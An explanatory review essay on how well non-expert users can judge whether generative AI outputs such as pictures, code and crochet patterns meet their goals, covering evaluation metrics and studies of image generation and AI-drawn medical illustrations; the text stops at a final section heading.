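# How well non-expert users can judge whether AI outputs meet their goals

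## Two kinds of output and how judgement of them is measured

Generative AI systems produce pictures, text, computer code and instructions from requests in ordinary language. Most people who use them are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the output's field, such as illustration, programming or medicine, though they may be experts in another. Lay users still have to decide whether an output serves their purpose. How well they do this depends on the kind of output, and the published figures depend heavily on how researchers measure their judgement.

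A woman who wants a yellow sun hat with a wide brim and a blue ribbon might ask an AI system for a picture of the hat to print on a party invitation, and then for a crochet pattern so that she can make it. She can judge the picture in a few seconds because everything that matters for the invitation is visible. She can see whether the ribbon is blue, and if she finds the brim ugly, no expert can prove her wrong.

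She can judge less of the pattern by reading it. She can see that it lists a yarn and a hook and numbers its rounds. She can also check some of the arithmetic. A round that starts with 18 stitches and adds 6 must end with 24, so a pattern that gives 30 at that point contains an error. But she has to start crocheting to find out whether the hat will fit, because its size depends on her yarn, her hook and how tightly she pulls the loops. A crown of 90 stitches measures about 56 centimetres around at 16 stitches to 10 centimetres, which fits an adult, but only 45 centimetres at 20 stitches, which fits a baby.

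The picture is a *directly inspectable output* because all the qualities that matter to the user are present when she looks at it. The pattern is a *procedural output*. Someone has to carry it out or run it, and its failures may appear only then. Recipes, programs and courses of action are also procedural outputs. Which kind an output is depends on the user's purpose as well as the file type. If the woman gives the same picture to a hatmaker as a design, she needs a brim that holds its shape in real yarn, and she can't tell whether it will by looking at the picture. Even with a directly inspectable output, a viewer in a hurry can miss a visible fault.

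### The gulf of evaluation

Long before generative AI, Donald Norman described two gaps that users of machines face. His book on everyday things shaped the study of how people use machines. The gulf of execution is the gap between knowing what one wants and knowing how to get the machine to do it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what one intended and what one knows the machine has actually done. Bactra Review's *The Psychology of Everyday Things* illustrates both with a video recorder. An owner who cannot work out how to record channel 4 on Thursday evening faces the gulf of execution. An owner who gets no warning that the machine will record channel 5 on Wednesday instead faces the gulf of evaluation. Lavin (2024), in *UX Design*, writes that the gulf of evaluation depends on how far a system provides something users can directly perceive and interpret in light of what they intended.

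*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reworks the gulfs for systems that take a description of a result and find the steps themselves. Someone who deletes a word in a text editor chooses the operation and sees its effect, but someone who types "write a to-do app" may receive hundreds of lines of code without having chosen any of them. The paper calls the remaining gap the Validation Gulf and divides it into *verification*, which means establishing that the output meets the user's objective, and *comprehension*, which means understanding the output and is the stronger requirement. A user can verify an output without comprehending it. For example, a woman who follows the hat pattern and ends up with a hat that fits has verified it for her purpose, even if she can't explain why six extra stitches per round make a flat circle.

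Terry and colleagues suggest that users may find it relatively easy to judge whether a generated image meets their needs, but that judging other outputs may take extensive work or be impossible. Their main example is code, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. They also cite a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and concluded that they could not certify it.

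These examples support an argument but are not based on measurements. They are also weaker evidence about lay users than they seem. The undecidability result rules out a method that works for every possible program, but someone with a to-do app has only one program to check, and can add a task, tick it off and see what happens. Terry and colleagues themselves list running the code in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, as a way to help users evaluate it. For images, they imagine a tool that links each word of the request to the matching region of the picture, which would be useful only if people sometimes overlooked omissions. The claim that pictures are easy to judge and code is hard is therefore a plausible hypothesis, but the size of the difference is unknown until someone tests users on both.

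A user who doubts an answer often takes the shortcut of asking the system to explain it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes why this may not verify the answer. The explanation given by a large language model (LLM, an AI model that learns from text and generates text) need not describe how the model reached its answer, and a plausible explanation can mislead. The paper treats the exchange as one between a prover with unlimited computing power and a human verifier who has limited resources and sometimes makes mistakes. In this setting, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a conflict when one exists, whatever the model replies. Adding up the stitches in a round comes close to that standard for arithmetic errors. Asking "are you sure this will fit?" does not, because the system can answer yes whether or not it will fit.

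### When quality shows

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can tell their quality, and the same categories apply to AI outputs. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can determine before purchase, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality may remain unclear even after use. Car repair is the standard example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the car runs and the owner notices no difference.

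The buyer of a credence good can still observe part of the result. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a car owner can see whether the problem persists. If the car now runs, however, she cannot tell whether the repair was larger than necessary, because she does not know what the problem required. She may not even know which repair the mechanic carried out. A manager who follows an AI system's advice to drop a product is in a similar position, since next year's sales figures do not include the sales the product would have made.

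The picture for the invitation is thus close to a search good, the crochet pattern to an experience good and the business advice to a credence good. But economists and marketers mostly treat these classes as a continuum, and for AI outputs it helps to classify each quality separately. The owner of a booking app can judge its colour scheme at once and its calendar by making a booking, but she may never learn how it stores passwords. *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists software as a prime example of a credence good, along with medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) makes a similar division for AI services, in which users can usually observe the price, interface and speed, but reliability and the later cost of errors remain partly hidden even after use.

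The analogy is limited because the economic models concern an expert seller who knows what the customer needs and may profit by cheating, whereas an AI system can be wrong without anyone in the exchange knowing the right answer. Remedies that change the seller's incentives, such as warranties, therefore transfer poorly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a remedy that transfers better, in which the customer asks the mechanic for the replaced part. She can confirm without any training that a replacement took place, but she needs some knowledge to tell whether the old part was faulty. Similarly, when an AI output comes with something to inspect, the user can see it but may not know how to interpret it.

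### Verdicts against a known answer

The most direct way to test a user's judgement is to show them outputs that the researcher already knows to be correct or incorrect. The user accepts or rejects each one, and the researcher counts how often the user is right.

Suppose a user sees 100 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. She accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 24 of the 40 wrong ones. She judges 70 outputs correctly (54 acceptances and 16 rejections), so her accuracy is 70%. Her *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that she accepts as right, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Of the 78 outputs she accepts, 24, or 31%, are wrong. A headline about this session could use any of these three percentages.

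In a second example, the same user has a better AI system that gets only 5 outputs in 100 wrong. She still accepts the same share of right outputs and the same share of wrong outputs as before.

| | 40 of 100 wrong | 5 of 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs she accepts (false positive rate) | 60% | 60% |
| Her accuracy | 70% | 87.5% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 31% | 3.4% |
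| Accuracy of a person who accepts everything | 60% | 95% |

Her accuracy rises by 17.5 points although she judges no better. The reason is visible in the formula. If *w* is the share of wrong outputs, *a* the rate at which she accepts right ones and *f* her false positive rate, then

accuracy = (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × (1 − *f*).

When *w* is small, the second term is almost zero, so the score barely reflects her ability to catch errors. In the last row of the table, a person who accepts everything from the better system without reading it scores higher than she does. The false positive rate also has a weakness, because a person can bring it down to zero by rejecting everything. A study therefore needs to report both acceptance rates, along with the share of wrong outputs in the test. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong may matter most for the user's welfare, and improving the AI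 system lowers it even if the user gets no better at judging outputs.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a measure of whether the justification an LLM gives with an answer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It sorts the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a judge who saw only the answer reached the correct verdict. A judge then sees the justification as well, and the score is the share of correct verdicts in each group, averaged with equal weight across the four groups. A judge who accepts every answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, so 0.5 overall, the same as guessing. Plain accuracy would give that judge 90% whenever the AI system is right 90% of the time.

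Zhu and colleagues mostly used other LLMs as judges, but they also ran a small study with people. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English reading each judged answers to competition-style problems, eight with a justification and eight without. They were correct 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. With 152 verdicts per condition, the difference is about four verdicts, too few to show that justifications reduce accuracy. The result does give some reason to doubt that justifications help readers who can work on the problem themselves. The study did not include lay users who cannot do so.

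### Other ways of measuring, and what they miss

An accept-or-reject verdict doesn't record the user's reason. A user may reject a faulty recipe because she dislikes coriander and still be marked correct. Researchers can instead ask users to list the flaws and compare their lists with one written by experts. This separates users who found the fault from those who guessed, but the comparison is only as good as the experts' list. In a simple count, a misspelt heading also matters as much as a missing safety step unless researchers weight the flaws.

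Where no correct answer exists, researchers often fall back on *rater agreement*, the extent to which different judges give the same verdict. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. If chance alone would make them disagree on half of the comparisons and they disagree on a tenth, alpha is 0.8. Alpha does not measure whether the judgements are correct. Ten people who share a misconception agree perfectly. Raters of generated images do disagree, and two people with different tastes can disagree about a picture while each is right about whether it suits their own wall.

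Another method sets the standard in advance by giving each participant a target, such as an existing picture, to reproduce with the AI system's help. The researcher can then compute how close the result is to the target. But a participant may see exactly what is wrong with the result and be unable to put it into a request, so the score reflects both judgement and prompting skill, which correspond to Norman's gulfs of evaluation and execution.

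Ratings are easier to collect. An *immediate rating* records the user's opinion before the result of acting on the output is known, and a *hindsight rating* records it afterwards. The two should rarely differ for a picture on an invitation, but they can differ a good deal for advice, as an experiment on shopping advice shows. Factors unrelated to the output can also influence immediate ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave participants different framings of the AI model they were about to use, and concluded that their evaluations followed expectations more closely than performance. That conclusion depends on a performance measure whose agreement with human raters varied by task. The study used an LLM to score what participants produced, and its scores correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.575 for image generation, but at only 0.171 for writing outreach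 messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. A weak link between user ratings and measured performance is hard to interpret on tasks where the LLM and human scores agree so little.

Ratings made in hindsight can also mislead. A bad plan can turn out well by luck, and a user who is pleased with a purchase doesn't know how the alternative would have turned out. Hindsight ratings work best for experience goods and worst for credence goods.

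The remaining method is the *execution test*, in which somebody carries out the procedure and examines the result, as crocheters do with patterns. This is the most conclusive way to assess a procedural output, but it takes time and materials. To assess the user's judgement as well, a researcher has to record what the user expected before the test and compare that with the result. A skilled tester may correct mistakes without noticing, and so pass instructions that would not work for a beginner. A single run also covers only the conditions of that run. An app may start, look normal and handle the first booking, yet confuse two customers with the same surname. Such a *silent behavioural failure* gives the user no sign that anything needs testing.

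### Assigned goals and own goals

Most experiments assign participants a goal. Researchers need to know what counts as a correct verdict, and the easiest way is to write the requirement themselves. In daily life, people bring their *own goal*, which they may not have put fully into words even for themselves.

In *ChatBench* (2025), participants used an AI system to answer exam-style questions that the researchers assigned from a standard benchmark. The researchers paid ten cents per correct answer to keep participants trying, and they acknowledge that someone with a real question of their own might behave differently. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) came closer to real use. Its researchers still picked the tasks, but they chose familiar ones with some emotional stakes, reasoning that most real tasks have subjective criteria of acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026),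 a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies recruited lay users or crowd workers, and that 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About a third simulated the AI's advice instead of building a real system.

The resulting error could go in either direction. Participants with nothing at stake may read carelessly, which would make lay users look worse at judging outputs than they are. But written requirements also tell participants what to check, which may make lay users look better than they are. A participant whose checklist includes "must fit a 56-centimetre head" knows where to look, whereas the woman with the hat has to realise unprompted that fit matters and that the pattern does not mention her head size.

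Using an outside rater does not solve this. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test whether a model suits them, annotators compared answers to coding requests from the standpoint of a user persona other than their own, and said this was difficult. When answers were long, several sometimes skimmed and relied on rules of thumb. They had the most trouble with requests that contained the most personal requirements. An outside rater can check the requirements a user states, but only the user has access to the unstated part of the goal.

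### What users report about checking

Surveys reach people with their own goals, but they rely on what those people report. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said that it never does. An open question asked whether people check results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave valid answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing the result with other sources, typically through a search engine.

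None of this measures ability, because Kelley and colleagues showed respondents no outputs to judge. The survey answers therefore can't be used to distinguish people who find errors from those who look but miss them. "Checking" also covers very different acts, from rereading for tone to consulting an expert, and people may overstate how much they check because it sounds responsible.

A more specific problem is when people check. Eleven per cent of the answers mentioned checking when a result looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what the person already knows. Kelley and colleagues point out that such users may skip verification when the errors are hard to spot. In the earlier example, if the user checks only the 22 outputs she was inclined to reject, and every check is perfect, she recovers the 6 right outputs she had doubted and her accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. But she never checks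 the 24 wrong outputs that looked fine to her, so her false positive rate stays at 60%, even though she can truthfully report that she checks whenever something seems off. As AI systems make fewer crude mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones will raise no suspicion.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an LLM to classify what users in real conversations wrote directly after an assistant's answer. Of 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable, 28.7% asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. This is compatible with the survey's 75%, which is the share of people who check at least sometimes, not the share of replies in which they do. The logs also omit checks made outside the chat, so a user who confirmed an answer with a search engine looks the same as one who accepted it without checking. Nor do the logs show whether users'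 challenges were justified. Checking may be laborious, since Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address.

### What alignment benchmarks test

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether AI systems behave as people intend. Two trained coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions. All 16 scored 0 on support for verification, a notion the audit takes from Terry and colleagues. A benchmark earned 2 on this dimension if it explicitly measured whether a system helps users verify, critique or understand an output, and 1 if it included explanations or evidence without testing whether they help.

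The list includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Several of the benchmarks have elaborate checking tools, such as checklists and LLM judges, but these are for the people who run the benchmark. A model can therefore do well on all 16 without making its users any better at noticing when it is wrong.

The coders took their dimensions from research on human–computer interaction, which may partly explain why they found that machine-learning benchmarks neglect them. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different rubric would change the results, and their three-point scale is coarse. But strict scoring alone can't easily explain the result for verification support, since even incidental explanations or evidence would have earned a 1. The coders agreed closely across the whole audit, with a Cohen's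 kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.87.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tried instructing models to provide the missing support, and had coders score 180 transcripts from three models on the same scale of 0 to 2. Instructions to support verification raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 whatever its instructions, and Llama 4 Scout responded only weakly. The coders scored the help that the transcripts contained, such as stated assumptions and uncertainties. These scores don't measure whether lay users with that help would accept fewer wrong answers, which would require counting users' verdicts, as in the table above.

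## Pictures made from a user's description

Terry and colleagues suggest that pictures are relatively easy to judge. If they are right, the woman who wants a picture of a sun hat for her invitation has a simple task. Several experiments are relevant, but most measure something slightly different from what she does. In some, strangers or software judged the pictures. In others, users rated their own results, but nobody checked the ratings.

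### Strangers judging a picture against a caption

Researchers who build image generators often pay crowd workers to score how well a picture matches the text used to generate it. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers from this field. Only 20 used human raters, and none of those reported how much the raters agreed.

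Otani and colleagues then ran a pilot with 200 captioned pictures. Half were real photographs, and the image generator Stable Diffusion had made the other half from captions. Workers rated each picture's realism and how well it matched its caption, both on five-point scales. With the usual general wording for questions and answer labels, Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was only 0.07 for the match and 0.18 for realism. More specific wording raised it to 0.26 and 0.39, so the wording caused part of the disagreement. For realism, the new wording also changed the question somewhat, from overall quality to whether the picture looked real or AI-generated.

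The choice of workers also mattered. Otani and colleagues gave the specific questions to groups of workers who had met different entry requirements. The real photographs provide a rough check on how carefully each group looked, because careful viewers should rate them well above the generated pictures.

| | Workers admitted on experience alone | Workers with "Master" status |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per picture | 12 seconds | 25 seconds |
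| Alpha, match to caption | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Alpha, realism | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Realism score, real photographs | 4.78 | 4.58 |
| Realism score, generated pictures | 3.81 | 2.65 |

The faster group's ratings of real and generated pictures differed by less than one point, while the slower group's differed by almost two. The groups consisted of different people, so time alone may not explain the difference. Still, the faster workers rated as fairly realistic the same pictures in which the slower workers found a good deal wrong.

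Agreement also depended on the captions. When workers with Master status rated how well images matched captions of everyday photographs, alpha was 0.48. It fell to 0.19 on deliberately difficult prompts, with long texts, rare words and misspellings. Otani and colleagues suggest that generators often fail badly on such prompts and that raters then struggle to score the failures.

*DreamSync* (2023), which describes a way of training image generators, replaces the general question with many narrow ones. An LLM turns each prompt into about ten questions with known answers. For the hat, these might include "What colour is the ribbon?" and "Is the brim wide?" Software then answered such questions about pictures from SDXL, a generator of the time. On average, the pictures got 83.5% of the details right, but only 45.5% of the pictures got every detail right. A picture with nine details out of ten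 can seem nearly perfect to one rater and useless to another who cares most about the tenth. Narrow questions might therefore also help human raters agree, because raters wouldn't have to decide how much each detail counts.

None of this shows that the woman misjudges her own picture. The request "a yellow sun hat with a wide brim and a blue ribbon" does not mention crochet, so one stranger may imagine a straw hat and mark a crocheted one down, while another doesn't mind. They disagree because the request left this open, but she knows which hat she meant. A low alpha among strangers is compatible both with a user who is always right about what she wanted and with one who often overlooks things, so researchers need to ask the user herself.

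### Users choosing between pictures for their own requests

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected people's judgements of pictures they had requested themselves. They built a web app and recruited users through social media. A user typed a request, saw two pictures, and either chose one or declared a tie. The app then kept replacing the rejected picture with a new one until the user changed the request. Their experiments used a version of the data with 583,747 training judgements from 4,375 users.

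Kirstain et al. also asked friends and colleagues to predict which picture a user had chosen. These outsiders saw the request and both pictures. They earned one point for matching the user's answer and half a point if only they or only the user declared a tie. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect prediction. PickScore, a model trained on other users' choices, scored 70.5%, a lead over the outsiders equivalent to about a dozen of the 500 test pairs.

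Kirstain and colleagues attribute the outsiders' modest score to missing information. A user starts with an idea, perhaps an incomplete one, and writes a request that may omit details. Outsiders see only the request. This supports the argument about the crocheted hat, but users may also choose almost at random when two pictures are about equally good, and nobody can predict a random choice. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing users the same pair again a week later. If they chose the same picture, their choices would reflect a stable wish that outsiders cannot see.

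Users could choose consistently and still miss flaws. Pick-a-Pic treats the user's choice as correct by definition, so no choice counts as an error. If a user choosing a portrait for an invitation looks only at the hat and picks an image in which the wearer has six fingers on one hand, the dataset lists that image as the better one, even if she notices the extra finger after printing the invitations.

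Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore, a model trained on users' choices, with a general model that scores how well pictures match text. PickScore often favoured the more attractive picture, sometimes at the expense of what the request said. Users had probably chosen beauty over literal accuracy often enough for the model to learn to do the same. Some may have decided that they liked the prettier picture better than what they had asked for, while others may not have noticed that something was missing. The data can't distinguish these two cases.

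### Matching a target that everyone can see

An experimenter can remove uncertainty about what a user wants by assigning the goal. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025), Jahani, Manning and colleagues recruited 2,059 people in the United States in December 2023 and gave each one of 15 pictures to reproduce. One target showed a woman in a surgical mask and black gloves with a red shopping basket. The target stayed on the screen beside the participant's own results. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, and the best fifth received another $8. The analysis covers the 1,893 people who met its conditions, such as completing ten attempts.

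Software scored how close each attempt came. A model called CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content and appearance get similar lists. Closeness is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists *a* and *b*, treated as arrows:

closeness = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

It equals 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. A generator produces a different picture each time, so Jahani and colleagues generated ten from every prompt and averaged their scores. They repeated the analysis with DreamSim, which follows human judgements of similarity more closely, and reached the same conclusions.

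Participants used the image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which an LLM rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Those using plain DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got about half of this improvement. The other half came from the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, which were 24% longer and more often refined an earlier attempt.

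This is indirect evidence that ordinary people can see how a picture differs from a target. They could hardly have adapted their prompts to the better model without noticing something useful about its results. But the experiment does not measure how accurately they saw those differences. The scores partly reflect prompting skill, and software picked each participant's closest picture for the bonus, so someone could have won it without being able to tell which of their attempts was best. To test judgement, researchers could ask participants to rank their own attempts, then compare the rankings with the measured closeness to the target.

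Correctly judging that a picture is wrong sometimes does little to help a user fix it. The LLM's hidden rewriting of prompts eliminated 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because it often added details or changed the meaning. Participants could spot an unwanted object by comparing the result with the target beside it, but they couldn't see the sentence that had added the object.

Most users also have no target image on the screen. The woman with the invitation has to compare the picture with an idea in her head, which may be vague and may change as she looks.

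### Wishes that form while the user looks

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for users who haven't fully decided what they want. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" sees a question about the icon's main element, with pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails as possible answers. When she clicks on one, the system adds her choice to an editable list of requirements and shows another question. When she is ready, an LLM turns the list into a detailed prompt.

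The system picks the next question by estimating how much the answer would help:

value of a question = importance of the feature × uncertainty about the answer.

The uncertainty is the Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability of each answer. If the system estimates that the user is equally likely to want a photograph or a drawing, the entropy is 1 bit. If it puts the chance of a drawing at 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. When two features are equally important, the system therefore asks about the one with higher entropy.

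Wen and colleagues tested the system with 128 people, half of whom used it for up to 15 minutes while the other half wrote and edited their own prompts. Each participant was given a type of picture to make, such as a logo, a poster or a dream interior, and came up with the idea for it. This is closer to pursuing a goal of their own than matching a target picture is, though the participants had no real app or room to use the result for. Afterwards they rated four aspects of how well the system had served their intentions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings added up to 21.84 with the new system, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 without it. People who seldom used image generators rated it as highly as frequent users did.

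The higher ratings could mean that the pictures fitted the participants' wishes better, or that their wishes changed to match the pictures. One participant began with a 21-word description of a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. After six rounds of pictures, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture. Wen and colleagues note that such elements emerged as the participant compared pictures. The participant would give a high rating whether the questions had uncovered an existing taste for murals or the participant had accepted a pleasant suggestion.

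In the logs, users typed their own answer in only 4.59% of their replies and otherwise clicked one that the system offered. Wen and colleagues point out that the offered answers may have covered most preferences, but also that typing takes more effort than clicking, and the logs don't show how much each contributed to the low rate.

A separate test supports the first explanation, at least in part. Wen and colleagues had an LLM play users whose goals could not change. On professional design tasks, their method produced pictures closer to the goal than the original prompts did, by 30.2% on one measure of similarity and 12.1% on another. The method can therefore improve the pictures themselves, and the human participants probably benefited from this too.

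However, a person who rates a well-fitting picture 6 and a poorly fitting one 4 may be judging equally well both times, so higher ratings don't show better judgement. Wen and colleagues suggest that the questions helped people clarify what they wanted and so evaluate the result better, but they base this only on participants' own ratings. A study could test it by showing participants the final picture a week later among similar ones that fit less well, and seeing whether they still pick it. If a user's wish changed along the way, that does no harm when she is content with the result and only wants a decorative picture, but it matters more if she then pays a builder to make the bedroom in the picture.

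Comments from the group who wrote their own prompts offer some evidence that users can notice faults in a picture even when they cannot fix them. Participants complained about wrong numbers of people, ignored constraints and details that changed from one attempt to the next. One was "only about 65 percent satisfied" because the system did not allow the last adjustments.

### Pictures that have to be factually right

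The hat on the invitation only has to please, but a drawing of a knee in a leaflet for patients has to be accurate, and the reader may have no way to tell whether it is. She can see all the relevant lines, but she would need to know where the tendons attach to judge them. *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomy Education* lists what anatomical correctness depends on, including the position, course, attachment and branching of each structure and the side of the body it is on. How polished a picture looks doesn't show whether it gets these right.

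For *It looks sexy but it's wrong* (2025), Ziman, Saharan and colleagues interviewed 17 people who make biomedical pictures or the software for them. The paper opens with AI-generated examples, including a shaded skull with holes missing or misplaced and an attractive diagram of a knee with misspelled labels and tendons attached at the wrong points. Thirteen of the interviewees already used generative AI somewhere in their work, but all agreed that it should not supply any significant part of a finished picture. They also expected errors to become harder to catch as the systems improve and people grow used to trusting them. This is an informed prediction, as the study did not test whether anyone, lay or professional, caught the errors.

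Ratings by professionals confirm that AI-generated pictures can look polished and still be inaccurate. In *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 direct evaluations of AI-generated medical pictures. In one, 33 health professionals each rated 110 DALL-E 3 pictures of normal and malformed hearts. They called the anatomy wrong or fabricated in 80.8% of the ratings. In another, reviewers scored human-made illustrations of corneal transplants at 97.1% and those from two AI systems at 29.2% and 37.5%.

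Viewers could tell little about these faults from a picture's appearance. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, pictures from DALL-E scored 2.00 for detail and clarity, on a par with human-made controls, but only 0.80 for anatomical realism and accuracy, far below the controls. A more realistic-looking picture can even be less accurate. *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* compared two generators on skin diseases and found that the more photographic pictures generally failed to show the specific disease, while the more cartoonish ones included telling signs such as the scales of psoriasis. That comparison was subjective and covered only 20 pictures.

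Most of these evaluations used generators from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates don't carry over to current systems. Newer tests still find errors, but subtler ones. *PaperBanana* (2026), which presents a system for drawing diagrams for research papers, reports that the system's main failures are unnecessary connections and arrows that join the wrong parts. In *SciDiagBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read scientific papers and Gemini 3 Pro Image draw a diagram for each. Three PhD students compared these diagrams with the ones the papers' human authors had published. They preferred the AI's version in 35 of the 105 pairs on which their verdicts were consistent enough to use.

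A third is a high share against published work, but the students gave an overall preference, so a clear layout could outweigh a wrong arrow. The share therefore doesn't measure how many of the AI's diagrams were correct. Wang, Li and colleagues scored layout separately from logical accuracy in their automatic evaluation because, they argued, presentation catches the eye while factual errors are harder to notice. They had also excluded plots, chemical structures and several other kinds of figure that demand exactness.

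### What is known about lay viewers

The raters in these evaluations were hardly ever people who would rely on the pictures. Where the summary by Wang, Song and colleagues gives the raters' background, they are health professionals, anatomists or medical trainees. Studies with lay raters tend to measure other things. In *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes*, laypeople and dental professionals both had difficulty telling AI-generated smiles from photographs of treated patients. In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues found that viewers rated AI-generated treatment results as more attractive than real ones, and that laypeople gave the highest ratings.

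Recognizing that a picture is artificial is a different skill from recognizing that it is wrong, because a synthetic picture can be anatomically perfect and human illustrators also make mistakes, such as putting a nerve in the wrong place. Attractiveness is even less related to accuracy, though it may matter to a patient who expects her own teeth to look like the picture.

A heart ultrasound experiment compared people with different training. *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models* showed participants 45 pairs of one real and one synthetic image. Cardiologists identified the synthetic image 63.7% of the time. Engineers and clinical researchers did so 53.3% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Specialist knowledge helped only a little, and participants were again judging only whether images were real or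 synthetic.

Differences among medical staff offer more relevant evidence. In the study of heart pictures, nurses and medical interns judged them more favourably than faculty members, paediatricians and cardiology experts did. Wang, Song and colleagues describe a similar pattern in eye pictures, where senior ophthalmologists were more critical than junior ones. If less training makes professionals more lenient, people with no training may well be more lenient still. But this extrapolates beyond the groups studied, and no study in the review reports the false positive rate of lay viewers on pictures with known errors, which would be needed to confirm it.

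Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could take correct illustrations, have an anatomist introduce one error into half of them, and ask patients or first-year students which ones they would trust. They would have to control for garbled text, because a reader who knows nothing about valves can still distrust a picture full of nonsense words. In the heart study, 85.2% of the ratings reported incorrect labels. This warning sign disappears as generators get better at rendering text. *SridBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o produces clear, well-expressed text in scientific illustrations, and that one of those illustrations showed the sun orbiting the Earth.

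### Visible faults, hidden faults and taste

The claim that pictures are easy to judge combines three different tasks, and a single picture can involve all of them.

| What is wrong | Example | Who can tell | How a researcher can test the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible fault | The ribbon is red instead of blue | Anyone who knows the request and looks | Ask about each detail separately |
| A fault visible only with knowledge | A tendon attaches to the wrong bone | Someone who knows the anatomy or has a reliable reference | Compare verdicts with those of experts |
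| A mismatch with taste | The brim looks ugly | The user | Ask the same user again later |

The claim is most likely to hold for visible faults, but viewers differ even in which of these they report. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generated Photorealistic Images of Human Anatomy*, Muhr, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed a classification of errors and applied it to 240 realistic pictures of people. Generators had particular trouble with hands and groups of people, both familiar to any viewer. Yet annotators agreed only to a limited extent about the errors, even though they had written definitions, which a user glancing at a picture for a few seconds does not have.

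The same kind of error can be obvious to one person and hidden from another. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) shows a diagram of a well-known cell signaling pathway in which the generator changed the protein name "mTOR" to "MOTOR". A biologist sees the mistake immediately, but to anyone else "MOTOR" is a correctly spelled, ordinary word that looks more trustworthy than the right label. Similarly, most adults can catch a picture of the sun orbiting the Earth, but it takes a chemist to catch wrong reaction conditions in a chemical diagram, an error SridBench also reports.

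Which faults matter depends on the user's purpose, as with the hatmaker. Even a red ribbon on the invitation is a fault only because the woman asked for a blue one, and she may decide she likes red better.

A user who lacks the knowledge to judge a drawing can sometimes compare it with a reference. If she doesn't know where a tendon should attach, she can put the drawing beside a page from an anatomical atlas and make the same kind of side-by-side comparison as Jahani and colleagues' participants. This works only if she suspects that she needs to compare, and finds a reference that shows the same structure from a similar angle. Asking an AI system to judge the drawing is easier but less dependable. In the study of corneal transplants, ChatGPT-4o graded the AI-generated illustrations much more favourably than the human reviewers did.

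## Crochet patterns tested by crocheting them

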